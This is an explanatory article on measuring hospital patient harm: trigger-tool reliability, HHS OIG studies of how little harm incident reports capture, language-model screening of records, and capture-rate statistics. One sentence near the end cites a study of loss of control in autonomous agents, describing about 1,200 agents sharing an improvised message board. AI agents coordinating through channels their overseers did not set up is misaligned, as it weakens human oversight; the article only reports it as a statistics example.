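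Classen led an early reliability study in 2008, in which reviewers read 15 practice charts, attended a two-hour training session and then read 50 more. Naessens and colleagues (2010) compared nurses and physicians on 1,138 records from US hospitals. In North Carolina, Landrigan and colleagues (2010) had both hospital employees and outside reviewers apply the tool at the ten hospitals where Sharek and Parry worked. In Sweden, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2012) gave five hospital teams the same 50 charts, and Mattsson and colleagues (2013) had two Danish teams review 240. The Health Quality & Safety Commission gives these results:

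| Comparison | Charts in the study | Kappa for adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Classen (2008), before training | 15 | −0.08 to 0.51 |
| Classen (2008), after training | 50 | 0.16 to 0.70 |
| Naessens, between reviewers | 1,138 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Naessens, nurses and physicians | 1,138 | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| Landrigan, within hospital teams | 2,341 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| Landrigan, within outside teams | 2,341 | 0.40 to 0.72 |
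| Landrigan, hospital and outside teams | 2,341 | 0.49 |
| Schildmeijer, five teams | 50 | 0.26 to 0.77 |
| Mattsson, two teams | 240 | 0.45 |

Agreement is usually better within a team than between teams. In the Swedish study, five teams reviewed the same 50 patients. Their estimates ranged from 27 to 99 events per 1,000 patient days, and only 7 percent of the events were found by all five. Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm, which better instructions might fix.

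IHI addresses the criticism that reviews are subjective by training reviewers, assigning two to each chart and having a physician make the final decision. Classen's 2008 results support the use of training, which raised agreement considerably, though not to a high level. Agreement also depends on the type of evidence. Naessens and colleagues found a kappa of 0.9 for the trigger of an INR above 6, which a reviewer can read directly from the chart, and 0.11 for over-sedation, which a reviewer has to infer from the notes. A hospital could reduce disagreement by keeping only triggers that can be read directly, but it would then miss much of the harm that appears only in a nurse's description.

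### Why harm rates differ so much

Five teams produced very different rates from one set of charts, so rates from different hospitals will vary even more. Hibbert and colleagues systematically reviewed 17 studies of general inpatients and found rates from 8 to 51 events per 100 admissions. The share of admissions with an event ranged from 7 to 40 percent, although it was between 20 and 29 percent in nine of the studies. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, pooled 54 studies with 194,470 admissions and found rates from 2.5 to 140 events per 100 admissions. Their pooled estimate is 30, but they calculate that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 165.

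Some of the variation between studies reflects real differences in harm. Studies of patients with an average age over 70 found 63.7 events per 100 admissions, against 25.9 in younger groups. Differences between reviewers explain a good part of the rest. Studies whose reviewers had experience with record review found 40.9 events per 100 admissions, against 12.4 for those with inexperienced reviewers. Studies that used a broader definition of harm than IHI's found 55.3, against 29.0 for those with a definition like IHI's. Eggenschwiler and colleagues looked at these factors one at a time, and many studies omitted the details, so their effects may overlap.

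Measured harm rates also depend on which events are counted. Kennerly and colleagues found that about 40 percent of events were present when the patient arrived, far more than Griffin and Resar estimated. A hospital that left these events out would look much safer than one that followed IHI's rule and counted them.

This spread supports Griffin and Resar's warning against ranking hospitals by their rates. It also casts doubt on national rates drawn from trigger studies and on comparisons between studies. Tight coordination may make rates more consistent. Norway and Sweden, which both review charts nationally, reported 15.2 and 16.8 events per 100 admissions in a joint study of about 30,000 records. But the figures could be close by chance, and similar rates don't show that the two countries' teams would agree on individual charts.

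### False alarms

The positive predictive value of triggers is the share that point to an adverse event. It was 30.4 percent for the 737 triggers that reviewers found in Unbeck and colleagues' study, and 17.1 percent in an earlier analysis of 16,172 records by Kennerly and colleagues (2013). The value varies widely from one trigger to another. In Kennerly's analysis, it was 100 percent for four triggers and zero for four others.

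How often a trigger indicates harm also depends on the patients. Among the older surgical patients studied by Wolf and colleagues, a 25 percent fall in haemoglobin indicated harm 95 percent of the time, and admission to intensive care did so 42 percent of the time. Mechanical ventilation indicated harm in 7 percent of cases in the study by Kennerly and colleagues, but in about 80 percent in the study by Naessens and colleagues. Many patients are kept on a ventilator after major surgery as planned, so a hospital that does a lot of such surgery would probably see more false alarms.

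False alarms don't add to a hospital's harm rate, but a reviewer with only 20 minutes for a thick chart has less time to find real harm after checking several of them. Resar, however, considers the accuracy of individual triggers secondary.

A high predictive value does not guarantee a good trigger list. A hospital could reach nearly 100 percent by keeping only triggers that are harmful by definition, such as infections acquired in hospital, but it would then miss most drug injuries. Researchers also need to measure sensitivity, which takes more work because somebody has to read records that contain no trigger. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues found that 66 of 100 trigger studies reported no predictive value of any kind, perhaps because of this extra work.

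### Harm that nobody wrote down

Reviewers miss some harm because they depend on what staff recorded. Classen and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that researchers who watch care directly find more harm than those who read charts afterwards. They therefore think their own finding of harm in 33 percent of admissions is probably too low.

Reviews that consistently undercount harm can still show a trend accurately, but a change in record-keeping can distort it. When a hospital introduces an electronic record that prompts nurses to describe every patient's skin, reviewers will find more pressure ulcers, and the measured harm rate may rise because the notes are better.

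Other sources can catch some of what trigger reviews miss. The Health Quality & Safety Commission cites a British study that tried seven methods of finding adverse events at one hospital and found little overlap among them. In a separate review of drug-related harm, trigger tools and incident reports had at most 10 percent of their events in common. Staff who report an event sometimes know things that aren't recorded in the chart, so a hospital that replaced reports with trigger reviews would lose information. Patients' accounts give trigger reviews some support. Across 23 Norwegian hospitals and hospital trusts, trigger-tool harm rates correlated with what patients said about their care, although patients had no part in the chart reviews.

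### Whether the method can detect change

In the best-known attempt to track harm over time with the tool, Landrigan and colleagues reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals over six years. They found 25.1 events per 100 admissions and no improvement, even though hospitals in the state had made notable efforts to become safer.

The efforts may have failed, but the study could easily have missed a modest success. The rate implies about 590 events, or roughly 100 a year if the records were spread evenly. By a rough calculation, with so few events, a steady decline adding up to a fifth would have had only about an even chance of standing out from random variation. Reviewers may also have improved with practice. Those in Unbeck and colleagues' study became faster as they went along, and if reviewers also become better at finding harm, the increase in detection can hide a real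 fall in harm.

Mattsson and colleagues' study is more discouraging for a single hospital. Two teams reviewed the same Danish charts and plotted the results over time, but random differences between the reviewers led them to different conclusions from the plots, a problem that a hospital with one team would never discover.

Trigger reviews detect large changes more easily than small ones. A 2005 study by Cohen and colleagues found that the share of admissions with a drug injury at one American hospital fell from 31 to 10 percent after staff began intensive monitoring with IHI's medication triggers. Disagreement among trained reviewers couldn't plausibly produce a fall that large by itself, but a before-and-after comparison at one hospital can't establish that the monitoring caused it.

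Bates and colleagues (2023) reviewed 2,809 records from 11 Massachusetts hospitals, using electronic charts and adding new triggers to IHI's list. Because they had more records than Landrigan's team and covered only 12 months, they could estimate the level of harm in that year quite well, but not whether it had changed. Comparing their rate with North Carolina's, or with the 3.7 percent from New York in 1984, would mix up any change in care with changes in the definition of harm, the triggers, the charts and the patients. Finding out whether care has become safer would require applying one method to records from both periods, preferably with reviewers who do not know which period a record comes from.

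### Computers and language models as reviewers

Computers find some triggers faster and more consistently than people do. In a British hospital's electronic records, an order for naloxone correctly pointed to harm 91 percent of the time, and an INR above 6 did so 38 percent of the time. But a computer can flag more charts than anyone can read. In *Multicenter Trial of the Emergency Department Trigger Tool for Adverse Event Detection*, Griffey, Schneider and colleagues ran an automated screen over 452,719 emergency department records from three sites. It found at least one trigger in 187,345 of them, or 41 percent, and the team could review only a sample of those.

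Language models can read free text that older software could not, and researchers have tested them on many kinds of medical notes. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review, includes 26 studies that used clinical notes or similar text. Results depend heavily on the task. They are often reported as an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number from 0 to 1. In one of the reviewed studies, GPT-4 scored 0.92 at picking out mentions of drug reactions. Katz and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, which was to find the passage describing the drug, the passage describing the injury and the link between them, and the average score was 0.455. Identifying the link was the hard part, as it is for human reviewers, who have to decide whether the treatment or the illness caused the injury.

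Much of the recent work concerns immune-related adverse events, in which a cancer drug that stimulates the immune system causes it to attack healthy tissue. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a study at two American medical centres in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored 0.56 to 0.59 per patient. Vanderbilt Health's *AI finds drug safety signals in clinical notes* (2026) quotes researchers as saying that such performance "does not rise to the level required for clinical decision support" but could help collect events across many hospitals. The three models are generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

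A better model will not remove every false alarm, because harm of any one kind is rare. One screen in the oncology review had about 95 percent sensitivity and 94 percent specificity, meaning that it correctly passed 94 percent of the encounters without an event. Yet its positive predictive value, the share of flagged encounters that involved an event, was only about 15 percent. These figures imply that about 1.1 percent of all encounters involved an event. Out of 10,000 encounters, the screen would find about 105 of the 110 with an event, but it would also flag 6 percent of the other 9,890, or about 593. If 30 percent of encounters had involved harm, 87 percent of the same screen's flags would have been correct. Most AI transcripts presumably contain no safety event, so screening them will be closer to the 1.1 percent case than the 30 percent case.

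For now, the most convincing results come from people working with a model. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) compares reviewers who looked for skin reactions in clinical notes with and without a model's help. With the model, the F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.88, agreement between reviewers (kappa) rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and the time per review fell by about half. Some of the gain in agreement may only mean that both reviewers followed the same suggestions, but shared mistakes would not explain the gain in accuracy. Other groups are trying models as an extra screen between the trigger and the physician. *Screening for Emergency Department Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (2026) does this with records from ten emergency departments.

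Skin reactions and diagnostic errors are narrow targets, but a replacement for the Global Trigger Tool would have to recognise any physical injury that care might cause. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes work on something closer to that, a model that searches medical records for safety events in general.

Models could help most with trends, because they can read every record instead of 20 a month. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (2026) describes models that learned from clinicians' grades on 1,876 discharge summaries and then graded 107,000. They scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on a held-out set, and grading the full set revealed trends that the project's usual samples had missed. Judging the quality of writing is easier than judging harm, but reading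 every record would be an advantage there too. A hospital that switched to a newer model would have the same problem as one that replaced both its reviewers in a month. But the new model, unlike new nurses, could reread all the old charts, so the hospital could recalculate the whole trend.

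## How inspectors measured what hospital reports miss

To track its own harm over time, a hospital needs reviewers who find about the same share of it every month. Testing a reporting system doesn't require that consistency. Reviewers find adverse events in patients' records, and then someone asks each hospital whether its own system had already recorded them. The result is still roughly right if reviewers miss some events, as long as staff were about as likely to report those as the ones the reviewers found.

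The Office of Inspector General at HHS (HHS OIG), the department's watchdog, has twice measured how much patient harm hospitals capture, using national samples of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. It estimated that hospitals had captured 14 percent of the harm to patients who left hospital in October 2008. For October 2018, it found that hospitals had failed to capture 49 percent. Capture probably improved over the decade, but the second study doesn't support a rate as high as half, and the two studies may not have measured quite the same thing.

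### Finding the events first

The work began when a 2006 law required the inspectors to report on "never events", a short list of disasters such as surgery on the wrong patient. After consulting congressional staff, the inspectors widened the question to any harm from medical care. They tested their methods in a case study of two counties. The hospitals apparently had no incident report for 112 of the 120 events, a result quoted in *OIG identifies nurse/physician medical record review as most effective way*, from ACDIS, an association of hospital documentation specialists.

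For HHS OIG's national study, *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2010), inspectors randomly selected 785 of the 999,645 Medicare patients who left acute care hospitals in October 2008. They dropped five because HHS OIG was investigating the hospitals that had treated them, leaving 780 patients with 838 hospital stays.

Nurses screened the records with a modified Global Trigger Tool. They sent a case to a physician if they saw signs of harm, if Medicare's billing data showed a diagnosis that the patient did not have on admission, or if the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. Of the 780 cases, 420 met at least one of these conditions. Physicians then read the records rather than a summary sheet, so they could correct the nurse's mistakes. Nobody reviewed the other 360 cases a second time, so the study missed any harm that met none of the three conditions.

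The physicians found 302 events, and 27 percent of the patients had at least one. HHS OIG calls 128 of them "adverse events" because each prolonged a stay, did permanent harm, required life-saving treatment, contributed to a death, or appeared on one of two official lists of serious events. It calls the other 174 "temporary harm events", meaning that the patient needed treatment but suffered no lasting damage. IHI would count most of both groups as adverse events. The main exception is harm from a failure to provide needed care, which HHS OIG includes, as in three cases of untreated constipation.

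The physicians also judged whether events were preventable, which IHI tells its reviewers not to do. They thought 44 percent of the events were clearly or likely preventable and 51 percent were not, and could not decide about the rest. Events contributed to the deaths of 1.5 percent of the patients, or a projected 15,000 Medicare patients in a single month.

### Asking the hospitals

The 302 events happened at 195 hospitals. About two years afterwards, the inspectors wrote to each hospital, identified the patient and the stay, and described what the physicians had found. They asked whether an incident reporting system had captured each event, and required supporting documents if it had or an explanation if it had not. They received answers from 189 hospitals about 293 events, a response rate of 97 percent.

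In some ways this was an easy test. The inspectors told the hospitals which patient to look up and what had gone wrong, so the hospitals didn't have to recognize any harm themselves. The inspectors also accepted a broad range of evidence, including infection-tracking logs, skin-care logs and the minutes of patient safety committees. But the hospitals did the searching, so the inspectors could check any evidence a hospital found but had to take its word when it said it found none.

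Hospitals had captured 40 of the 293 events. The HHS Office of Inspector General estimates that hospitals capture 14 percent of events nationally (13.7 percent before rounding, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.0 to 18.4). Eleven of the 40 were in departmental systems, so the hospitals' central safety staff had immediate access to only 29, or about one in ten of the 293 events.

### What the hospitals had missed

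Hospitals captured some kinds of harm far more often than others. The table shows a selection.

| Type of event | Events found | Captured by the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Pressure ulcer (stage I, stage II or unstaged) | 19 | 5 |
| Delirium or another change in mental state | 29 | 7 |
| Excessive bleeding related to medication | 15 | 2 |
| Low blood sugar | 17 | 2 |
| Urinary retention | 11 | 0 |
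| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |
| All events | 293 | 40 |

Without the five falls, the overall rate would have been 12 percent. The 24 cases of fluid overload are the most striking, because hospitals across the country had dealt with this injury and none had a record of it as an incident. Staff must have noticed that something was wrong, since even a temporary harm event by definition needed treatment, but they presumably treated the patient without reporting the injury.

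Hospitals were no better at capturing serious harm than temporary harm. They had captured 12.9 percent of the more serious events and 14.2 percent of the temporary ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death, they had captured two. Four of those they missed were fatal bleeds in patients on blood thinners, the kind of harm that the INR and vitamin K triggers are meant to find.

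Even if hospitals captured a quarter of such events, a sample of only 18 would include two or fewer captured events about one time in seven. The study is therefore too small to show that hospitals capture deaths as poorly as they capture other events, but it gives a safety officer no reason to assume that the worst cases reach the reporting system.

Hospitals did no better at capturing events that officials had singled out in advance. They captured none of the five events in the sample that were on the National Quality Forum's list, the source of the term "never event", and one of the eight on a list of hospital-acquired conditions for which Medicare no longer pays hospitals extra.

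### Why staff had not reported them

Administrators said that staff had not seen 62 percent of all the events as reportable, and that another 25 percent went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. If staff had reported every event of the kinds they usually report, the capture rate would have been 38 percent. Reminders, extra time and a shorter form might move a hospital towards that figure, but most harm would still go unreported until staff changed their idea of what a report is for.

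Administrators said 9 percent of events went unreported because they were not on the hospital's mandatory list, yet none of the 34 hospitals the inspectors interviewed kept such a list. The inspectors interviewed only hospitals that had captured at least one event, so the lists may have belonged to other hospitals. Some administrators may also have been thinking of a state's list, or guessing.

### What hospitals did with the reports they had

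Nurses had filed 31 of the 40 reports. Hospitals investigated 28 of the events but not the other 12, because those seemed isolated and unlikely to recur. Five events led to a change in policy or practice, three of them only after staff had reviewed several events together. The reviewers had found 293 events in all, so fewer than one in fifty led to a change.

The reports may be part of the explanation. Hospitals could produce the complete form for only 19 of the 40 events. All 19 gave the date and place, and 16 included a written description, but only ten mentioned contributing factors. Several administrators told the inspectors that these factors were the most useful thing a report could contain, because they can reveal a common cause, such as a confusing label, behind different injuries.

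Reports like these are weak evidence that an event is isolated. If staff report about one event in seven, a hospital with seven similar injuries will have one report on average, and the reported injury will look isolated.

### How firm the 14 percent is

According to HHS OIG, hospitals may have captured more events than they disclosed because two years had passed, some kept poor records, and they may have worried about confidentiality and legal liability. The estimate could therefore be too low. The missing forms show that some records were poor, since hospitals had kept only basic archived details, such as the type of event and the date, for 21 of the 40 captured events.

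Lost or withheld reports could not plausibly explain the main result. If hospitals had lost or withheld as many reports as they found, the rate would have been 27 percent. For the rate to reach 50 percent, they would have had to lose or withhold 107 reports, nearly three for every one they produced. The nine events with no answer matter even less, because the rate would have been 16 percent if hospitals had captured all nine.

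A more serious objection is that the physicians counted too much as harm. Clinicians might say that nobody should expect an incident report for a known side effect or for a slight injury that staff quickly put right. Administrators gave one of those two explanations for about 22 percent of the events. Without those events, hospitals would have captured about 18 percent of the rest. A narrower definition of harm would therefore have raised the figure, but the reporting systems would still have missed most events.

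The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled, and assumes the physicians correctly identified which of them were harmed. Another panel would have identified somewhat different events, just as the five Swedish teams differed on their 50 charts. The study also doesn't measure reporting for younger patients, whose injuries staff may report more or less often.

### The same test ten years later

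HHS OIG repeated the two-stage review with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) reports that 25 percent of the patients had come to harm, compared with 27 percent in the earlier review. The reviewing physicians judged 43 percent of the events preventable. HHS OIG warns against directly comparing the harm rates because both its methods and the Medicare population had changed.

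For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), HHS OIG inspectors surveyed 179 hospitals in 2023 about 299 harm events, nearly five years after the patients had gone home. Hospitals answered for 266 of the events. They had captured 94 (35 percent) and had not captured 49 percent. The inspectors could not tell whether the hospitals had captured the remaining 16 percent, about 42 events.

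So "about half" is the share that hospitals missed. Saying that they captured about half assumes that every unclear event was in a system somewhere. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* slightly overstates the confirmed 49 percent, but its title would be true of the events with an answer if hospitals had missed at least four of the unclear ones. The next table shows how much the percentages depend on these choices. They come from plain counts of the sampled events, without the adjustments that HHS OIG makes for its national estimates.

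| Treatment of doubtful events | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Count only confirmed captures, out of all events with an answer | 14% | 35% |
| Leave out events with an unclear answer | 14% | 42% |
| Count unclear answers as captured | 14% | 51% |
| Count unclear and missing answers as not captured | 13% | 31% |
| Count unclear and missing answers as captured | 16% | 57% |

The figures in the 2008 column vary little because that study had few missing answers and no unclear category. Inspectors counted an event as missed unless the hospital showed that it had captured it. Under the same rule, the 2018 result would have been 35 percent, so "14 to 35 percent" is the closest to a like-for-like comparison. Even the lowest 2018 figure is about twice the highest 2008 figure, and sampling error could not explain a gap that large either.

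The five-year delay before the second survey probably made the hospitals' results look worse. More staff had left and more records had gone missing by then, so some of the unclear answers may be events that hospitals had captured but could no longer trace. For this reason, the true improvement could be larger than it looks.

### What counts as capturing an event

The change in the question's wording is harder to deal with. For the 2008 events, the inspectors asked whether "an incident reporting system" had captured the event. For the 2018 events, they counted an event as captured if it was in the hospital's incident reporting "or other surveillance systems". Surveillance means that the hospital looks for harm, for instance by checking laboratory results for infections, instead of waiting for someone to file a report.

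HHS OIG seems to regard these as the same measure. Its 2022 study describes the earlier 14 percent as the share of events in incident reporting systems "or other internal surveillance systems". This is partly justified, since the inspectors had accepted infection logs the first time. But if a hospital's quality team had found an injury while reviewing charts and recorded it in the team's own database, the hospital could truthfully have answered no to the earlier question and yes to the later one. Such reviews were already common at the time of the first interviews, when 18 of the 34 administrators said they used them alongside incident reports.

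Most or all of the improvement between 2008 and 2018 could have come from hospitals searching their own records, with front-line staff reporting about as little as before. According to Fierce Healthcare, medical record review flagged 54 percent of the 94 events captured in 2018, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40 percent. In 2008, staff noticed 24 of the 40 captured events in the ordinary course of care. Without the events that record review flagged, the 2018 capture rate falls to about 16 percent, hardly more than in 2008. Excluding all of them overcorrects, because a reviewer who finds harm in a chart may well file an incident report, and checks of patient records also uncovered a few of the 2008 events.

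Hospitals probably know about a larger share of the harm they cause than they did in 2008, perhaps two or three times as large. It is unclear whether staff report more of it. *Adverse Events* (2025), HHS OIG's overview of the series, says only that hospitals "may have improved" at capturing harm and calls the new results similar to those of a decade earlier.

The reasons for the misses had changed little. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) reports that staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, usually because they saw them as known complications or a normal part of the patient's course. Another 20 percent were hard to tell apart from the underlying disease. Recording the event was not standard practice for 16 percent of the missed events, or 18 percent in Fierce Healthcare's account. The 62 percent from the earlier study is a share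 of all events, and would be 72 percent as a share of missed events.

Again, hospitals were no more likely to capture serious events than temporary ones. They were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures than other kinds of harm. Teaching hospitals missed more than other hospitals, and HHS OIG thought this might be because they provide more complex care.

Hospitals also seem to have investigated a smaller share of the events they captured. Inspectors had enough information about 48 of the 94 events, and hospitals had investigated 17 of those, or 35 percent, compared with 70 percent in the earlier study. Eleven led to some improvement, such as staff training or closer monitoring. A drop would be expected if hospitals now learn of more events through routine searches, since staff are under less pressure to respond to an entry in a surveillance database than to a colleague's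 report. But the samples are small, and the 46 events without enough information could change the result.

### Nobody tests the reporting systems

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must "track medical errors and adverse patient events". Most show that they comply through accreditation, in which a private body inspects the hospital. Three accreditors had approved 98 percent of the hospitals in the first study, even though those hospitals had captured only 14 percent of the harm.

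The inspectors interviewed officials from all three. Surveyors look at what a hospital has done to improve safety, and only examine its method of collecting events if the survey turns up a problem. For example, one official said, surveyors follow the care of selected patients, and if one of them has caught an infection, they check whether the hospital detected and reported it. This check is fairly thorough, but it depends on the hospital having harmed one of the patients the surveyor happened to select. A hospital can also choose what to present, and may show its electronic infection surveillance instead of its incident reports.

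The officials defended this approach by saying that hospitals gather data on events from many sources and that surveyors may lack the expertise to judge a reporting system. They also worried that requiring one method would discourage hospitals from developing better ones. These are decent reasons not to prescribe a method, but they don't explain why nobody measures the result. A surveyor could look for harm in a few dozen charts and check whether the hospital had recorded it, without understanding the hospital's software. Waiting for evidence of a problem is especially unhelpful because a hospital that captures very little harm will have little evidence to show.

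### Reports to the states

About half the states also require hospitals to report certain events to them. The inspectors checked these reports against the same two samples, but the results have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly despite the apparent improvement.

HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012) found that state rules required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 events, but hospitals had reported three. All three were in Pennsylvania, which accounted for 21 of the 35 because it required reports of events of any severity. Six of the 32 unreported events had contributed to a death. Hospitals had internal records of four of the 35 events and reported three of those to the state, so the inspectors concluded that hospitals were mostly failing to identify events rather than withholding ones they knew about.

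The later figure, from HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, covers only events that hospitals had already captured. Hospitals had to report 15 of these 94 events but reported only five. The 15 include infections that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires hospitals to report to a national database. For state requirements alone, hospitals reported one event in eight, compared with three in four before. These numbers are too small to establish a decline, but they show that a hospital can record an injury, have a legal duty to report it, and still not do so.

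Some of the underreporting came from confusion about the rules. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the physicians who reviewed the case found that it had developed more than three days after admission. In another case, the physicians attributed a death to a five-day delay in surgery for dying intestinal tissue, and hospital staff could not confirm whether they had reported it. HHS OIG counted "don't know" answers as unreported, so the real number of reported events may be a little higher than five.

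### What became of the recommendations

In 2012 HHS OIG asked CMS and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to list events that hospital staff should consider reporting. It also asked CMS to give accreditors guidance on assessing how hospitals track harm. Both agencies agreed. HHS OIG asked for the guidance again in 2022, and in July 2024 closed the original recommendation as superseded. It now lists new guidance for surveyors among the steps HHS agencies have taken.

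In 2025 HHS OIG broadened the request for a list, recommending that CMS and AHRQ agree with other organisations on common definitions of harm, so that an injury counted at one hospital is also counted at the next. Both agencies accepted the recommendation, but HHS OIG's page on the study shows it as open and unimplemented for both, with updates due from CMS in October 2026 and AHRQ in February 2027. CMS also agreed to have its quality contractors help hospitals find the gaps in their systems, but that recommendation is unimplemented too.

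The remaining recommendation was for CMS to have surveyors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track and respond to harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. HHS OIG closed the recommendation as "unimplemented" in November 2025, less than four months after publishing it.

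## How to calculate what was missed

An organisation that keeps records and an incident register can estimate its own underreporting without an outside inspection. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication, but the margin of error is often far wider than people expect, and each formula depends on an assumption about events that nobody found.

### The capture rate

The inspectors' test of hospital reporting comes down to one division:

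capture rate = events found by review that are also in the register ÷ all events found by review

In *Detecting inpatient falls by using natural language processing of electronic medical records*, reviewers read a hospital's records for August 2010 and found 80 falls. Staff had filed incident reports on 52 of them, so the hospital's capture rate for falls was 52 ÷ 80, or 65 percent.

Another month would have given a somewhat different figure. Write *c* for the capture rate and *n* for the number of events that the reviewers found. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

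*c* ± 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *n*)

which here runs from about 55 to 75 percent. To halve that margin, the hospital would need four times as many falls.

The formula assumes that whether one fall is reported doesn't depend on whether the others are, which is often untrue. A nurse who thinks a confused patient's falls are not worth reporting will probably report none of them. Suppose the 80 falls had happened to 20 patients, four each, and staff had reported either all of a patient's falls or none. The reviewers would have observed 20 decisions instead of 80, and the interval would run from 44 to 86 percent.

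Most clusters are looser than that. Statisticians describe them with a design effect, which is the number to divide *n* by before using the formula:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of events per patient, and *ρ* measures how alike a patient's events are in whether they get reported. It is 0 if knowing whether one fall was reported doesn't help predict whether the others were, and 1 if staff always report either all of a patient's falls or none. With four falls per patient and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. The 80 falls then carry as much information as 32 unrelated ones, and the interval is 48 to 82 percent.

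Analysts who don't want to guess *ρ* can resample. They draw patients at random from the reviewed group, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with, then recalculate the capture rate from all the events of each patient drawn. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results is the interval. Clustering does not always matter much. When the HHS Office of Inspector General allowed for its sampling design, its interval was only about half a percentage point wider than the simple formula gives, presumably because most of the harmed patients had just one or two events.

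Repeated events can also distort the reporting rate. *Measuring falls events in acute hospitals* (2010) covers 245 falls by 153 Australian patients. The hospitals' reporting systems held 185 of the falls, or 76 percent, but staff were less likely to report a patient's later falls. A reviewer who checked only each patient's first fall would have overestimated the reporting rate.

AI systems can produce much larger clusters. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, points out that runs which share an environment, a task or a model are not independent, and recommends resampling whole groups of them. In one incident Bouke describes, about 1,200 agents used the same improvised message board. Suppose reviewers find 60 unrelated events, 12 of them in the register, and one incident like this, also in the register. The capture rate is 21 percent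 (13 ÷ 61) if they count the incident once, but 96 percent (1,212 ÷ 1,260) if they count each agent as a separate event.

### Flagged and unflagged records

With a million records, nobody can read them all, and a small random sample may contain no events. A two-stage review gets around this if reviewers read a random sample of the records that the first screen flagged and, separately, a random sample of the unflagged ones. The estimate is

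total events = *N*₁ × (*x*₁ ÷ *n*₁) + *N*₀ × (*x*₀ ÷ *n*₀)

where *N* is the number of records in a group, *n* the number that reviewers read, and *x* the number of events they found. The subscript 1 stands for flagged records and 0 for unflagged. Here is an invented case:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Records reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
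| Events found | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Records that each reviewed record stands for | 20 | 490 | |
| Estimated events | 1,000 | 980 | 1,980 |

Events are 50 times rarer among the unflagged records, but there are 49 times as many of these records, so they contain about as many events as the flagged ones. The screen's sensitivity is therefore only about 51 percent.

Pooling the two samples would greatly overstate the number of events. Reviewers found 52 events in 3,000 records, and applying that rate to all one million records gives more than 17,000 events, nearly nine times too many. *Validation of nursing documentation regarding in-hospital falls* describes a review with the same problem. Reviewers read 1,232 of 31,571 hospital stays and found a fall in 47.9 percent of them, because they had concentrated on records likely to contain one. After adjusting for how they had sampled, they estimated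 that 1.9 percent of stays included a fall.

The least certain figure in the invented case is 980, because it rests on only two events. The 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.24 to 7.2 events per 2,000 records, which becomes roughly 120 to 3,540 events when multiplied by 490. The flagged sample adds an uncertainty of about 270 events either way, but this barely changes the overall range.

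Suppose the organisation's register holds 150 true events from these records. The capture rate is then 150 ÷ 1,980, or about 8 percent. If the unflagged records contain only 120 events, the rate rises to 150 ÷ 1,120, or about 13 percent. If they contain 3,540, it falls to 150 ÷ 4,540, or about 3 percent.

An organisation that skipped the unflagged sample would divide 150 by 1,000 and report a capture rate of 15 percent, which is nearly double the best estimate and above the range. The figure would also look more precise, because its only uncertainty would come from the flagged sample.

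Reading more records narrows the range slowly. If reviewers read 20,000 unflagged records instead of 2,000 and found 20 events, the capture rate would lie between about 6 and 9 percent. Dividing the original 3,000 reviews differently helps much less. The best split, about 370 flagged records and 2,630 unflagged ones, would reduce the margin of error by less than a tenth.

Each event found in the unflagged sample adds 490 events to the estimated total, so a single mistaken judgement there can badly distort it. If reviewers wrongly saw an event in one harmless record per thousand, they would report two events on average in the unflagged sample even if it contained none. Two or three people should read each record in which an event was found before anyone puts that event into the formula.

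Counting the register's own 150 entries gives a more stable capture rate than looking up the 52 sampled events in the register. Suppose the register holds six of the 50 flagged events and neither of the two unflagged ones. The six stand for 120 events, so the capture rate is 120 ÷ 1,980, or 6 percent. If the register also held one of the unflagged events, the rate would jump to 31 percent. Before counting the 150 entries, though, somebody has to confirm that each one meets the reviewers' definition of an event and comes from the same million records.

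### When reviewers find nothing

If the reviewers had found no events in the 2,000 unflagged records, the formula would have estimated zero unflagged events. The rule of three better reflects the uncertainty by giving an upper limit on the rate. If *n* independent records contain no events, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. This is because, if events occur at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* records all lack one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

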